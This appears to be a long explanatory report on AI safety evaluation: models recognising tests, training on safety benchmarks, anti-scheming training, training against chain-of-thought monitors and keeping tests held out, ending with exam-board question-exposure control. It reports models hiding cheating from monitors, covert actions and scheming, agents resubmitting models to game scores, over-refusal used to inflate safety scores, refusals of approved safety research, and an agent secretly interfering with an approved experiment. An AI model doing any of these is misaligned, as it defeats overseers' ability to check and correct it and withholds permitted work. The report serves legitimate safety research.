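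Outside evaluators are often less able than the developer to check any of this. Souly and colleagues never saw GPT-5 voice awareness of being tested, but this is very weak evidence that it was unaware, because they couldn't read its reasoning and it wrote little while using tools. To look for unvoiced awareness, an evaluator needs access to the model's internal activity, which third parties usually lack unless the developer provides it or publishes the weights.

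### Making tests more realistic

If models behave well because they recognize tests, one remedy is to write tests that look like ordinary work. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two changes to its auditing tool. A second model checks each of the auditor's moves and sends back any that look implausible for a rewrite, and researchers revised the scenarios by hand. On Claude models, the new scenarios alone cut voiced awareness of being tested by a median of 21.7%, the checker alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. If the two changes had worked independently, the combined cut would have been about 51%, so their effects overlapped only a little.

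Most models misbehaved about as often as before. This is mildly reassuring, because if awareness had been hiding a lot of misbehavior, more of it should have appeared once awareness fell by nearly half. But the revised scenarios also presented temptations later and more subtly, and some models missed them. A model that misses a temptation gets the same good score as one that resists it, so missed temptations could have offset any increase in misbehavior.

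The researchers revised the scenarios until models voiced less suspicion that they were being tested. Goodhart's law applies to test authors as well as to labs, so this process may have selected scenarios that models recognize as tests without saying so. Anthropic expected unvoiced awareness to fall too, but acknowledged that it had no concrete evidence of how much.

Souly and colleagues distinguished two reasons a model might suspect it is being tested. The environment may seem fake, for instance because a simulated user doesn't behave like a person or a program returns obviously invented output. The task itself may also seem suspicious, because few people ask an assistant to do something so sensitive. To reduce the first problem, they built a close imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, on top of Petri. They then took summaries of real jobs from their institute's use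 of Claude Code and ran those jobs in the imitation.

On these ordinary tasks, models could hardly tell test transcripts from real ones. Most did worse than chance when asked which of two transcripts came from a test, and the best, Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios remained recognizable even in the improved environment. Every model questioned rated them as more test-like than real use, often citing the high stakes. A realistic environment therefore seems achievable, at least for testing models from late 2025, but it doesn't make an unusual task look like real use.

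A test can still be representative when a model recognizes it from the task itself. If real requests of the same kind would arouse the same suspicion, the model will behave the same way with users. Souly and colleagues make this argument for cases where tests and real use contain the same tasks. But nobody can compare tests with real use when the tests cover situations too rare or dangerous to have occurred yet. Suspicion is very uncommon in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its programming assistant Codex, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns.

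One test result in the UK AISI study also held up outside the test. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research that they described as inappropriate, especially work on reducing a model's autonomy. Sonnet 4.5 refused in the same way while the researchers were preparing the study, when one of them asked for help formatting the scenario descriptions. Two such incidents don't establish a rate, but they show that behavior in a recognizable test can still carry over to real work. Refusals also limit what evaluators can learn, because they give no evidence about whether the model would have sabotaged the work if it had accepted.

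The most realistic tests use real conversations, and OpenAI has built some from its production traffic. These tests avoid invented scenarios, but how a lab uses the results can still cause problems. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that when a lab turns misbehavior it catches into new tests and then optimizes against them, it may keep selecting for models that misbehave only where they expect no monitoring. OpenAI still considers these tests worth running but has become significantly more cautious about overfitting to them.

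## Can training on safety tests produce real improvement?

Training on safety tests can produce real improvement, at least in small models and for failures that several existing tests already cover. The best evidence comes from an August 2026 study in which AI agents trained open models to score better on public safety benchmarks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner first released the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, then changed the title to the more cautious *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

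### Ten failures and their tests

Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received the model's scores. It then tried again, with access to the other agents' results. The target models had 2 to 7 billion parameters, and all had plenty of room to improve.

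The agents optimized for three to five benchmarks per failure. For deception, they used three parts of MASK, and for jailbreaks, HarmBench and two sets of attacks from JailbreakBench. Each failure also had a hidden test, which the agents never optimized for.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Hidden test | Gap closed on the optimized tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Repeated pushback from a user | 26% |
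| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | StrongREJECT | 67% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it is processing | InjecAgent | 79% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage | New text-adventure games | 41% |
| Deception | Contradicts its own belief under pressure | DeceptionBench | 82% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Checking summaries | 40% |
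| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Two-person scenes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | Cases under European privacy law | 57% |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | Choices between reward and ethics | 96% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions | 39% |

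The last column shows how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the best method closed. For a single test whose maximum is 1, the formula is

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that improves from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. To combine the tests for one failure, Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If the score on any test doesn't improve, the combined score is zero, so an agent couldn't neglect one test and make up for it on the others.

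A method also had to pass a capability check on mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. The check rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these fell entirely below the untrained model's. This was lenient, because a score usually had to drop by more than 11 to 13 points for the method to fail. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The abstract first described general capability as preserved and now describes it as "largely" preserved, which is more accurate.

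### What the agents could and couldn't do

The agents knew which benchmarks they were optimizing and the target model's baseline score on each, but they never saw a test item. A monitor read their code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agents trained the target model on their own material and used the benchmark scores only to choose among methods. The study therefore doesn't show what happens when a lab trains on the test items themselves or uses a test's grader as the reward.

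The winning method for deception used no training data from the MASK test, but its data covered much the same kinds of pressure. It trained the target model to give the same answers under pressure that it had given to plain questions. It also trained the model to correct false statements, such as a wrong capital city, planted in passages it was given to continue. Each false statement had a true counterpart in an otherwise identical passage, so the model couldn't succeed by contradicting everything.

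The figures in the table are too high because they come from the best of roughly 150 methods. If all 150 were equally good, each score averaged three tests of 200 items, and the untrained model scored 50%, luck alone would overstate the share of the gap closed by the top-scoring method by about 10 percentage points. The true bias is probably smaller, because the methods differed in quality. It could still account for a good part of the 26% for sycophancy, but little of the 82% for deception.

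Some agents tried to exploit this luck. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model." None of the cheating attempts became a reported result.

### Did the gains carry over?

The top-scoring method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on the hidden test. Nobody chose these methods by their hidden-test scores, so taking the best of 150 doesn't bias this comparison. However, the hidden tests were fairly similar to the optimized ones. Chen and colleagues chose them to probe the same mechanism in a different setting, and for power seeking and privacy they used a separate part of a benchmark the agents had already optimized for.

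For each failure, the researchers then picked the leading method with the best hidden-test score. That method also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and in Petri audits it reduced the failure in almost every comparison. The audits are the strongest evidence because nobody had used them to train a model or choose a method.

Some gains appear to have carried over much better than others. On prompt injection, the winning method closed 79% of the gap on the optimized tests and cut the Petri audit score, which runs from 1 (best) to 10, from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the possible improvement. On deception, it closed 82% of the gap on the optimized tests but cut the audit score only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the possible improvement. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, since Petri scores the worst moment in a conversation designed to cause trouble. The difference may be because all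 three deception tests came from MASK, while the prompt-injection tests came from two separate benchmarks.

For the same two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places in the rankings. The median method did nearly as well as the winner on prompt injection (2.5 against 2.1, where lower is better) and slightly better on deception (5.4 against 5.7), though the deception difference is well within the margin of error. The winners therefore had higher optimized scores than the median methods but did little or no better in the audits. Audit results did not clearly get worse toward the top of the rankings, as they would past the peak of the overoptimization curve, but four methods per failure are too few to establish the curve's shape. One deception method at the bottom of the rankings had a positive combined score but did worse in the audits than the untrained model.

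### One benchmark or several

To test whether using several benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues scored one team of agents only on Open Prompt Injection, one of the three tests for that failure. The team's winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. It closed only 2.0% on the second test and did worse than the untrained model on the third (−11.9%). Chen and colleagues concluded that the improvement was specific to one benchmark.

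The same method also closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the study's own hidden test. That number appears in the study's chart but not in its discussion of the chart. Someone who had checked the method only on InjecAgent would have concluded that training on one benchmark generalized very well. A single hidden test can therefore be misleading, even if nobody has optimized for it.

The jailbreak experiment was larger. Three teams of eight agents each optimized a different benchmark, and together they trained and scored 453 methods.

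| Benchmark the team optimized | Gap closed by the median agent's best method | Average change of the winner on three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% | Within 0.03 of zero |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% | Within 0.03 of zero |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% | Within 0.03 of zero |

The changes in the last column are on a scale from 0 to 1. For every team, scores improved on one of the three other benchmarks and got worse on two.

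These results are good but not conclusive evidence for breadth. The broad and narrow prompt injection runs can be compared on only one test that neither optimized for, InjecAgent, and both improved on it. The jailbreak runs are better evidence, because none of the three narrow winners improved on average, while the broad run's winner improved on its hidden test.

Training on a broader set of tests should also help for a mathematical reason. In the earlier steepest-ascent example, a unit of honesty added 1 point, a unit of test-specific skill added 2, and 20% of the gain was real. Suppose the reward is instead the average of four tests, each with its own test-specific skill. A unit of honesty still raises the average by 1 point because it helps on all four tests, but a unit of skill at one test raises it by only half a point. Steepest ascent therefore increases each skill half as much as honesty,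 so each skill adds a quarter of a point for every point that honesty adds. Together the four skills add as much as honesty does, so half the gain is real. With 16 tests, the real share would be 80%.

This works only if the tests have different flaws. A shortcut that raises every score is rewarded as much as real improvement, however many tests are used. For jailbreak tests, one such shortcut is refusing more requests of every kind. Adding more jailbreak tests would not reveal it, but Chen and colleagues checked for it by also giving the models harmless requests. Among methods optimized on HarmBench, those that failed the refusal check closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. In the worst case, a model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the check required 58%.

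### When the audit becomes the score

For larger models, Chen and colleagues scored training methods with Petri itself. Twelve agents spent a week training GLM-4-32B, and another twelve trained Qwen2.5-72B. Each attempt went through 548 audit conversations, which a judge rated on ten kinds of harm. The combined score increased with the number of ratings a method improved and the size of the improvements. The best acceptable methods closed 21.6% of the gap on GLM-4-32B and 38.7% on Qwen2.5-72B.

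Refusing more was again the easiest way to score well. One rejected version of the smaller model scored 48.0%, more than twice the winner's score, and did better on nine of the ten harms, but it refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 failed the refusal check. The winner barely passed it, which tends to happen when agents search for the highest score that still passes a check.

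In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after full training. A small, well-chosen dataset may produce most of the improvement that full training does on these ten failures, or the audit may miss much of what full training adds. The Petri scores are consistent with either explanation. Chen and colleagues warn that the result doesn't directly apply to overall alignment.

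These runs trained on Petri, which the main study had used as an independent check, and all the reported safety gains are Petri scores. The checks on refusals and evaluation awareness also used ratings of the same conversations, and the awareness check would miss any awareness that the model didn't put into words.

Running Petri again with fresh scenarios would be a weak check, because the auditor and judge would miss the same problems. It would be better to swap the roles and use the public benchmarks as the audit test, since the agents had not optimized for them in these runs. Using an auditor and judge from another developer would also help. However, the public benchmarks might be too easy to reveal much about a model as capable as Opus 4.8.

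### Practice on near-copies

Anthropic has tried narrow training on its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model misbehaved 22% of the time on average. They wrote thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it resisted the temptation, but the rate fell only to 15%.

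Training on responses that also explained the model's values lowered the rate on the original tests to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%. But training on near-copies of those tests did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. Although most of these experiments trained the model to imitate good transcripts, Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same scenarios.

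The researchers also tried a dataset that looked different from the tests. In it, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Training on this dataset worked as well on the original tests with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and it also improved the audit results. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misbehavior was 19%.

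Only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were trained on the near-copies. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. This is another reason to discount Sonnet 4.5's alignment scores, besides its awareness of being tested.

### Training o3 and o4-mini not to scheme

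OpenAI and Apollo Research had reported a more encouraging result in September 2025, which Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn explains in *Can you just train models not to scheme?* They trained o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions, such as lying or deliberately hiding important information. They used covert actions as a stand-in for scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, because current models rarely pursue such goals consistently.

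The researchers first gave each model practice tasks and a set of written principles, including a rule against deception. They kept the attempts in which the model acted openly and reasoned from the principles. They then trained the model to produce those attempts without seeing the principles. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on similar tasks, rewarding the model's actions but never its reasoning.

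The practice tasks were narrow. In most of them, the model could finish only by secretly breaking a rule, so the right response was to decline and say why. Others looked almost identical but had an honest solution, and were included to keep the model from learning to refuse everything.

The test consisted of 26 environments unlike the practice tasks, covering sabotage, deliberate underperformance, misrepresented facts and other behavior. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Staff read the model's reasoning in every flagged case and counted only cases with clear intent to deceive. A looser definition might roughly double all the rates, but the reduction would still be about thirtyfold.

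The written principles are a likely reason that narrow practice generalized here when optimizing one benchmark in the August 2026 study did not. The trained models usually cited the principles correctly when explaining why they would not act covertly, which fits Kutasov and colleagues' finding that teaching reasons works better than teaching actions alone. But capability could also explain the difference, since o3 and o4-mini are much more capable than the small models in the August study. No experiment has separated the two explanations.

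The models could also have learned to be honest only when they suspected a test of honesty. Stated awareness of such tests rose to about 5% in both models, from about 2% in o3. If the models voiced every suspicion, the extra 3% of cases could explain at most 3 points of o3's 12.6-point fall in covert actions. Hobbhahn also thinks awareness probably can't explain the whole improvement, but unvoiced suspicions could explain more than 3 points.

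To test whether awareness of being tested affected behavior, the researchers edited the models' reasoning. When they removed thoughts about the test and let the models continue, covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted such thoughts into other reasoning, covert actions fell from 24% to 18%. So awareness makes the models behave better. But the researchers chose these attempts based on what the reasoning contained, so the rates don't show how much of the overall improvement awareness explains.

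Two further experiments support the view that the change was real. In one, the researchers gave o4-mini a secret goal of sabotaging GPT-5, then applied the same anti-scheming training. The model then attempted sabotage less often and tended to do it openly, though the researchers could still find covert cases. In the other, they followed the anti-scheming training with coding practice that used more than 100 times as much computing power. The rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.9%. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains would survive later training.

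### When a higher score should count as real

A rise in score should count as real to the extent that the model also improves on tests that nobody used to train it or to choose between versions of it. There should be several of these tests, with different formats and graders, because relying on InjecAgent alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about the narrow prompt-injection method. A lab should report the improvement on these tests as its estimate of progress, since the score it optimized will usually overstate it.

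More unseen tests won't expose a model that refuses everything or behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, because both habits raise scores on all of them. Evaluators also need to check that the model still does ordinary work and that the improvement remains when it doesn't suspect a test. Chen and colleagues' main results are fairly well supported on the first point but less so on the second. The anti-scheming results include broad tests and evidence that the improvement persists, but the researchers could only partly rule out that the model's awareness of being tested affected them.

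Even a real improvement may not extend to other kinds of misbehavior. After Anthropic's models improved on the original blackmail tests, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues looked for other failures in models from several companies (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026). In one new scenario, an AI research agent objected to an experiment that its team had approved. Claude Opus 4.8 interfered without permission in 5 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those.

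Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would make models fail, so these rates don't measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use. They also don't show that the progress on blackmail was false. A lab could accurately report that its model had become much less likely to blackmail people and still know little about whether the model would secretly change an experiment that conflicted with its preferences.

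## Which tests should be kept out of training?

Suppose a lab has ten good tests of honesty. Each test it trains on gives the model more varied practice but leaves one fewer for checking whether the practice worked. If the lab trains on all ten, it may well have a more honest model but no way to show it. Researchers disagree about how to divide tests between training and checking, though they have mostly argued about monitors, which check a model's answers, chain of thought or internal activity for misbehavior. A lab that uses a monitor as a training reward has the same problem as one that uses an outside test that way.

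### The case for a reserve

Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) gives the strictest rule, which is that developers should train on a model's final output but never on a technique for analyzing how the model reached it. Developers need that technique to notice misbehavior, and training on it teaches the model to defeat it.

Rohan Subramani, founder of the research lab Aether, describes an example in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026). OpenAI researchers trained a model on programming tasks and penalized it when a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought (CoT). The model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning. Subramani points out that the monitor was easier to evade because it never saw the finished code. Still, anyone who relied on that monitor alone would have concluded that the training had worked.

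Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, takes a less strict position in a comment on Subramani's post. He sees no strong principled reason to allow training on behavior but not on the chain of thought. He insists on at least one test, ideally several, that can reveal what the model is really thinking and that the lab never trains on. He adds that "you don't train on anything remotely similar to it either." Without such a test, nobody can tell a model that has learned to behave well from one that has learned to look good. He thinks the chain of thought is the best candidate for this test.

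The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly recommends that, all else equal, developers should prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice." Developers can break this norm by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the nonprofit Redwood Research, describes a technical error that exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the training reward in about 8% of episodes. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

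### The case for training on more of the tests

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, who studies the internals of language models at Google DeepMind, objects to a blanket ban. He argues that all training pushes a model toward some stand-in for good behavior, such as a judge's rating of its answers, and that whether other stand-ins are safe to train on is an empirical question. He also questions how much it would help at present to keep tools for reading a model's internals in reserve, because he doesn't trust any existing lie detector.

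Bronson Schoen, who co-wrote the study of metagaming in o3, replied to Nanda that labs need a detector they have not trained on. A lab that trains on a model's answers can still check its chain of thought, and if it trains on that too, it can check the model's internal activity. Once it also trains on the internal activity, it has nothing left to check. Schoen also complains that labs tend to use a technique until somebody proves that it causes concealment, when they should first have to show that it doesn't. Keeping a detector out of training matters even more for outside evaluators, who often see only a model's answers. If a lab trains on their test, they can't check the model's reasoning instead and need another behavioral test.

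Subramani tentatively favors training on some stand-ins for good behavior, and maybe many. A single detector may be easy to fool, but when a model is trained against several strong and varied ones, behaving well may be easier than learning a separate trick for each. The evidence he cites is encouraging but limited. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers trained a model against a monitor of its reasoning, and a monitor of its output still worked afterward. The research organization FAR found that training with a lie detector could produce either honesty or evasion, depending partly on the detector's accuracy.

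Subramani also thinks labs have a better option than just penalizing the misbehavior they detect. A judge model could describe the misbehavior in general terms and draw a principle from it, and the lab could then train the misbehaving model to reason from that principle. This resembles o3's anti-scheming training, which generalized well. But he would use training mainly against careless work and reward hacking. He thinks a lab should probably not deploy a model it catches scheming.

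Holding back the most relevant scenarios also has a drawback, which Subramani raises in reply to Kokotajlo. A model may not learn to behave well in high-stakes situations if it never trains on anything close to them. He notes that parents don't usually avoid teaching a child how to behave in some situations just to see whether their other lessons carry over.

How much a lab loses by keeping tests out of training depends on how well training on other material carries over. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an early negative result. A model given documents about well-behaved AIs partway through its training ended up about as well aligned on realistic chat and agent tests as one given documents about misbehaving AIs. However, training on the advice about ethical dilemmas that Kutasov and colleagues used did carry over to quite different tests. A lab may therefore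 be able to hold back its most relevant scenarios without losing much if it finds good substitutes, but it can't assume that any material about good behavior will work.

The reply to MacDermott's post adds a reason to train on some tests early. If a model's values become harder to change as training goes on, early practice on a test might shape those values, while later practice might only teach the model how to pass. This is plausible, but nobody has established that current models' values become harder to change in this way.

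*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* sets out the trade-off formally. Suppose that 50% of the models a lab might produce are aligned, 40% are schemers that its monitor would catch, and 10% are schemers that it would miss. If the lab leaves the monitor out of training, it has a 10% chance of being fooled. If training eliminates the detectable schemers and changes nothing else, the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers is 50 to 10, so the chance of getting an aligned model rises to 83%, but the chance of being fooled also rises, to 17%.

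On those assumptions, the post concludes that a lab concerned about catastrophe should almost never train against the monitor. But a lab that discarded every model it caught and tried again until one passed would also face a 17% risk. Leaving the monitor out of training helps only if the lab is willing to stop when a model fails, or learns something useful from the failure. The post also considers the hope that training generalizes to schemers the monitor can't detect. In this example, the risk would fall below 10% if training made more than four in ten of them aligned. It would rise well above 17% if, as MacDermott assumed, training mostly taught detectable schemers to hide.

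Both sides value tests kept out of training, but Subramani might accept ones that resemble the training tests more closely if this let a lab correct much more bad behavior. He suggests that a lab could also judge the result by thinking through how its training works. One commenter replied that giving up held-out tests altogether would be an emergency measure, because only they can show whether training produced good behavior or just hid bad behavior. For third-party evaluation, the commenter has the better argument. Subramani's policy might produce the more honest model, but outsiders usually can't inspect the training, so they need other evidence.

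### When two tests share a blind spot

In *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* (2026), Rauno Arike takes a position between the two. He would not rule out training on any measure in advance, as long as the lab keeps some measures that are uncorrelated with the ones it trains on. This is harder than setting a few tests aside, because a test left out of training can still be wrong in the same ways as one used in it.

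Suppose a model writes 1,000 letters to donors, and 100 of them are dishonest. Of these, 60 give a false figure and 40 mislead the donor by leaving the figure out. The lab then trains the model on a test that counts only false figures. The model stops giving false figures, but only 30 of those 60 letters become honest. The other 30 now mislead the donor by leaving the figure out.

| | Before training | After training |
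|---|---|---|
| Letters with a false figure | 60 | 0 |
| Letters that mislead by omission | 40 | 70 |
| Caught by the training test | 60 | 0 |
| Caught by a held-out test that also counts only false figures | 60 | 0 |
| Caught by asking readers how many trainees they think found work | 100 | 70 |

Even if the held-out test in the fourth row had new scenarios, another author and a judge model from another company, it would still seem to confirm that the lab had eliminated dishonesty, when the true reduction was 30%. It would expose a model that had merely memorized the training scenarios, but it can't detect omissions any better than the training test can. Asking readers what they believe works here because that method's errors are different from the training test's. For instance, it might count an honest but confusing letter as a lie.

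A held-out test's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value as a check. Suppose a training test and a held-out test each catch 90% of an untrained model's lies. If their mistakes are unrelated, the held-out test also catches 90% of the lies that the training test misses. If both miss the same lies, it catches none of them. After training, most of the remaining lies are likely to be ones that the training test misses, so the held-out test's value depends on the share of those it catches. An evaluator can estimate this share before training by having people label a set of transcripts and running the held-out test on the lies that the training test missed. The estimate could still be wrong if training produces a new kind of lie.

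Plaut (2026) built a partial safeguard against shared errors into an experiment in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*. The experiment used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which an agent works with simulated tools. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of medicine without saying by how much. A model without safety training guessed a dose and entered it in the record, while a safety-trained version asked the user for the amount.

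Two judge models, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3 32B, separately scored attempts at every task from 0 to 3 for both safety and helpfulness. To check that models learned a general notion of safety rather than one judge's quirks, Plaut trained some models on GPT-5 mini's scores and had Qwen judge the results, then did the reverse with other models. He also trained on a random half of the tasks and tested on the other half, averaging the results over three different splits. Safety training raised the scores substantially even with the other judge, so the gains can't have come only from flaws peculiar to the judge used in training.

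However, both judges used the same safety instructions and the same list of risks for each task. If the list omits a risk, both judges may overlook it. The instructions also focus on whether the agent took risky actions, so an agent that refuses to do anything typically gets a full safety score. Switching judges can't correct this, but the separate helpfulness score gives such an agent zero. Across Plaut's training runs, safety and helpfulness moved in opposite directions fairly consistently. The models had become safer partly by becoming less helpful, which the safety scores alone would not have shown.

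Plaut scored each trained model only with the judge that was not used to train it. If the training judge had also scored the model, the difference between the two gains would have given a rough estimate of how much improvement was specific to that judge. This estimate would still have missed any errors the two judges shared.

Tests can be correlated because they share blind spots from the start, but Arike warns that training on one measure may also make another less reliable. A 2026 study by Aether Research found that measures kept out of training do sometimes become worse at distinguishing good behavior from bad.

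### How often to use a held-out test

A lab that saves its held-out test for the end of training learns of a problem when it is most expensive to fix. If the lab tests the model every week, it can see roughly when the behavior got worse, or when the test results stopped matching other evidence, and return to an earlier checkpoint. But each time the lab changes the training because of a result, it tunes the training a little more closely to the test.

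Beren Millidge, whom Subramani quotes, suggests keeping a set of tests that the lab never trains against and aborting the whole process if the model fails any of them. This limits how much the lab can learn from each test, as long as the lab doesn't start again after aborting. But it probably will start again with different methods, and the new run will then be partly a response to the failure. Aborting is also expensive. According to the reply to MacDermott, a company probably wouldn't discard more than a few training runs if each cost $10 billion.

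Millidge also suggests testing a model more strictly the more times it has been revised. Suppose a dishonest model has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck. If a lab revises the model ten times without making it honest, and the chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one version passes. To bring this down to about 10%, the lab needs a test that only 1% of dishonest models pass. This is the Bonferroni correction, a standard way to limit false positives by dividing the acceptable error rate by the number of attempts. A stricter test will usually fail more honest models too. The correction also accounts only for luck. If the lab studies each failure and fixes only what the test caught, a dishonest version's chance of passing rises with every round.

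Machine-learning researchers commonly divide their data into one part for training, one for making decisions during training, and one for a final measurement. A lab with ten honesty tests could train on five, consult three during training, and save two for the end. It should accept that the three will gradually become less informative, though more slowly than the five, according to MacDermott's argument. The final two should be the tests whose mistakes differ most from those of the other eight. The lab should also decide in advance what it will do if the model fails them.

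*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* proposes letting a company train on a measure if it evaluates the version of the model from before that training and makes that version just as available as the new one. The evaluation would then be sound for the older model, but it would not show whether the extra training had made the newer one better or worse, and users may well prefer the newer one.

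Outsiders who test only the finished model can't tell how often the lab acted on earlier results. *We need 3rd party training run assessments* therefore proposes that third parties also examine intermediate checkpoints, the training rewards and the developer's response to warning signs. With that record, an evaluator could tell a model that passed on its first attempt from one that the lab had revised after each of nine failures.

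## How do exam boards limit and rotate the use of their questions, and would it work for AI?

Every use of a held-out test shows its questions to somebody, so its owner has to limit its use. Exam boards have done this for decades. With paper tests, it was fairly simple. *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm* (1993) explains that boards usually limited how often they reused a test form (a complete set of questions) and how often a candidate could retake the test. These limits stopped being enough when boards began testing on computers almost every day from the same stock of questions.

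### The GRE on computer

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, introduced a computer version of the test in November 1993. ETS gave the paper version four times a year with new questions each time, but it offered the computer version nearly every day and reused the questions. It used one pool of questions until September 1994 and a second for the next three months, according to FairTest's *ETS and Test Cheating*. FairTest campaigns against the misuse of standardized tests, but its account draws on depositions by ETS officials.

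In late 1994 the test-preparation company Kaplan sent 20 employees to take the test once each and remember what they could. The Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994) reported that together they collected 70% to 80% of the questions. Kaplan didn't assign them parts to memorize, because it wanted to imitate a few friends comparing notes. It showed the results only to ETS. ETS president Nancy Cole pointed out that coaching companies had a commercial reason to oppose computer testing, but she later conceded in a deposition that one or two people with good memories could have given a later candidate a substantial advantage.

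ETS suspended the computer test for a week and planned to add question pools and hundreds of questions, according to *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (The Daily Pennsylvanian, 1995). It also sued Kaplan, which paid $150,000 and agreed not to memorize and reproduce the questions again, according to *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998).

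These measures did not stop organized sharing. The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002) describes candidates in East Asia posting memorized questions on Chinese and Korean websites. Test officials compared score changes in 40 countries and found a significant rise only in China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea. ETS withdrew the computer version there and went back to paper, which was expected to affect more than 55,000 candidates a year, according to CBS News' *Jig Is Up For GRE Cheaters*. One of ETS's own test designers had warned that exposure control could never rule out an organized group memorizing questions and passing them on.

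### Why adaptive tests overuse their best questions

The computer GRE was an adaptive test, which chooses each question according to the candidate's earlier answers. A right answer generally leads to a harder question and a wrong one to an easier question. To choose well, the computer needs to know how candidates of different ability are likely to do on each question. Item response theory supplies this with a formula for the probability of a correct answer. In a common version, a candidate of ability θ answers correctly with probability

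P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here *b* is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a candidate has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, *a*, determines how sharply that chance rises with ability near that point. An item with high discrimination separates candidates just below that ability from those just above it.

An item's information measures how much an answer helps the examiner estimate a candidate's ability. It equals a² × P × (1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the candidate's probability of answering correctly. Its maximum is a²/4, reached when the item's difficulty matches the candidate's ability, so an item with a discrimination of 2 can give four times as much information as an item with a discrimination of 1.

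An adaptive test that always picks the most informative question keeps using the same few. It usually starts with the same estimate of everyone's ability, so every candidate gets the same first question and one of only two second questions (Gu, 2007, *Designing Optimal Item Pools for Computerized Adaptive Tests with Exposure Controls*). *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing* (Han, 2018) simulated 2,000 candidates who each answered 20 questions from a pool of 400, and more than half of the pool never appeared. *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (Su, Choe and Chang, 2025) simulated 100 people of similar ability who each answered 20 questions from a pool of 120. Always picking the most informative question used only about 25 of the 120, so a thief would have needed to learn only those 25 to prepare someone of that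 ability.

### Capping how often a question appears

A test question's exposure rate is the share of test administrations in which it appears. In 1985, Sympson and Hetter proposed a way to cap this rate. By 2002, methods based on theirs were the testing industry's de facto standard, according to *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests* (van der Linden and Veldkamp, 2002).

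The Sympson-Hetter method separates selecting an item from giving it to the candidate. Suppose the computer selects an item for 60% of candidates, but the board wants no more than 20% to see it. The computer then gives the item to a third of those candidates, since 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2. For the rest, it sets the item aside and tries the next best.

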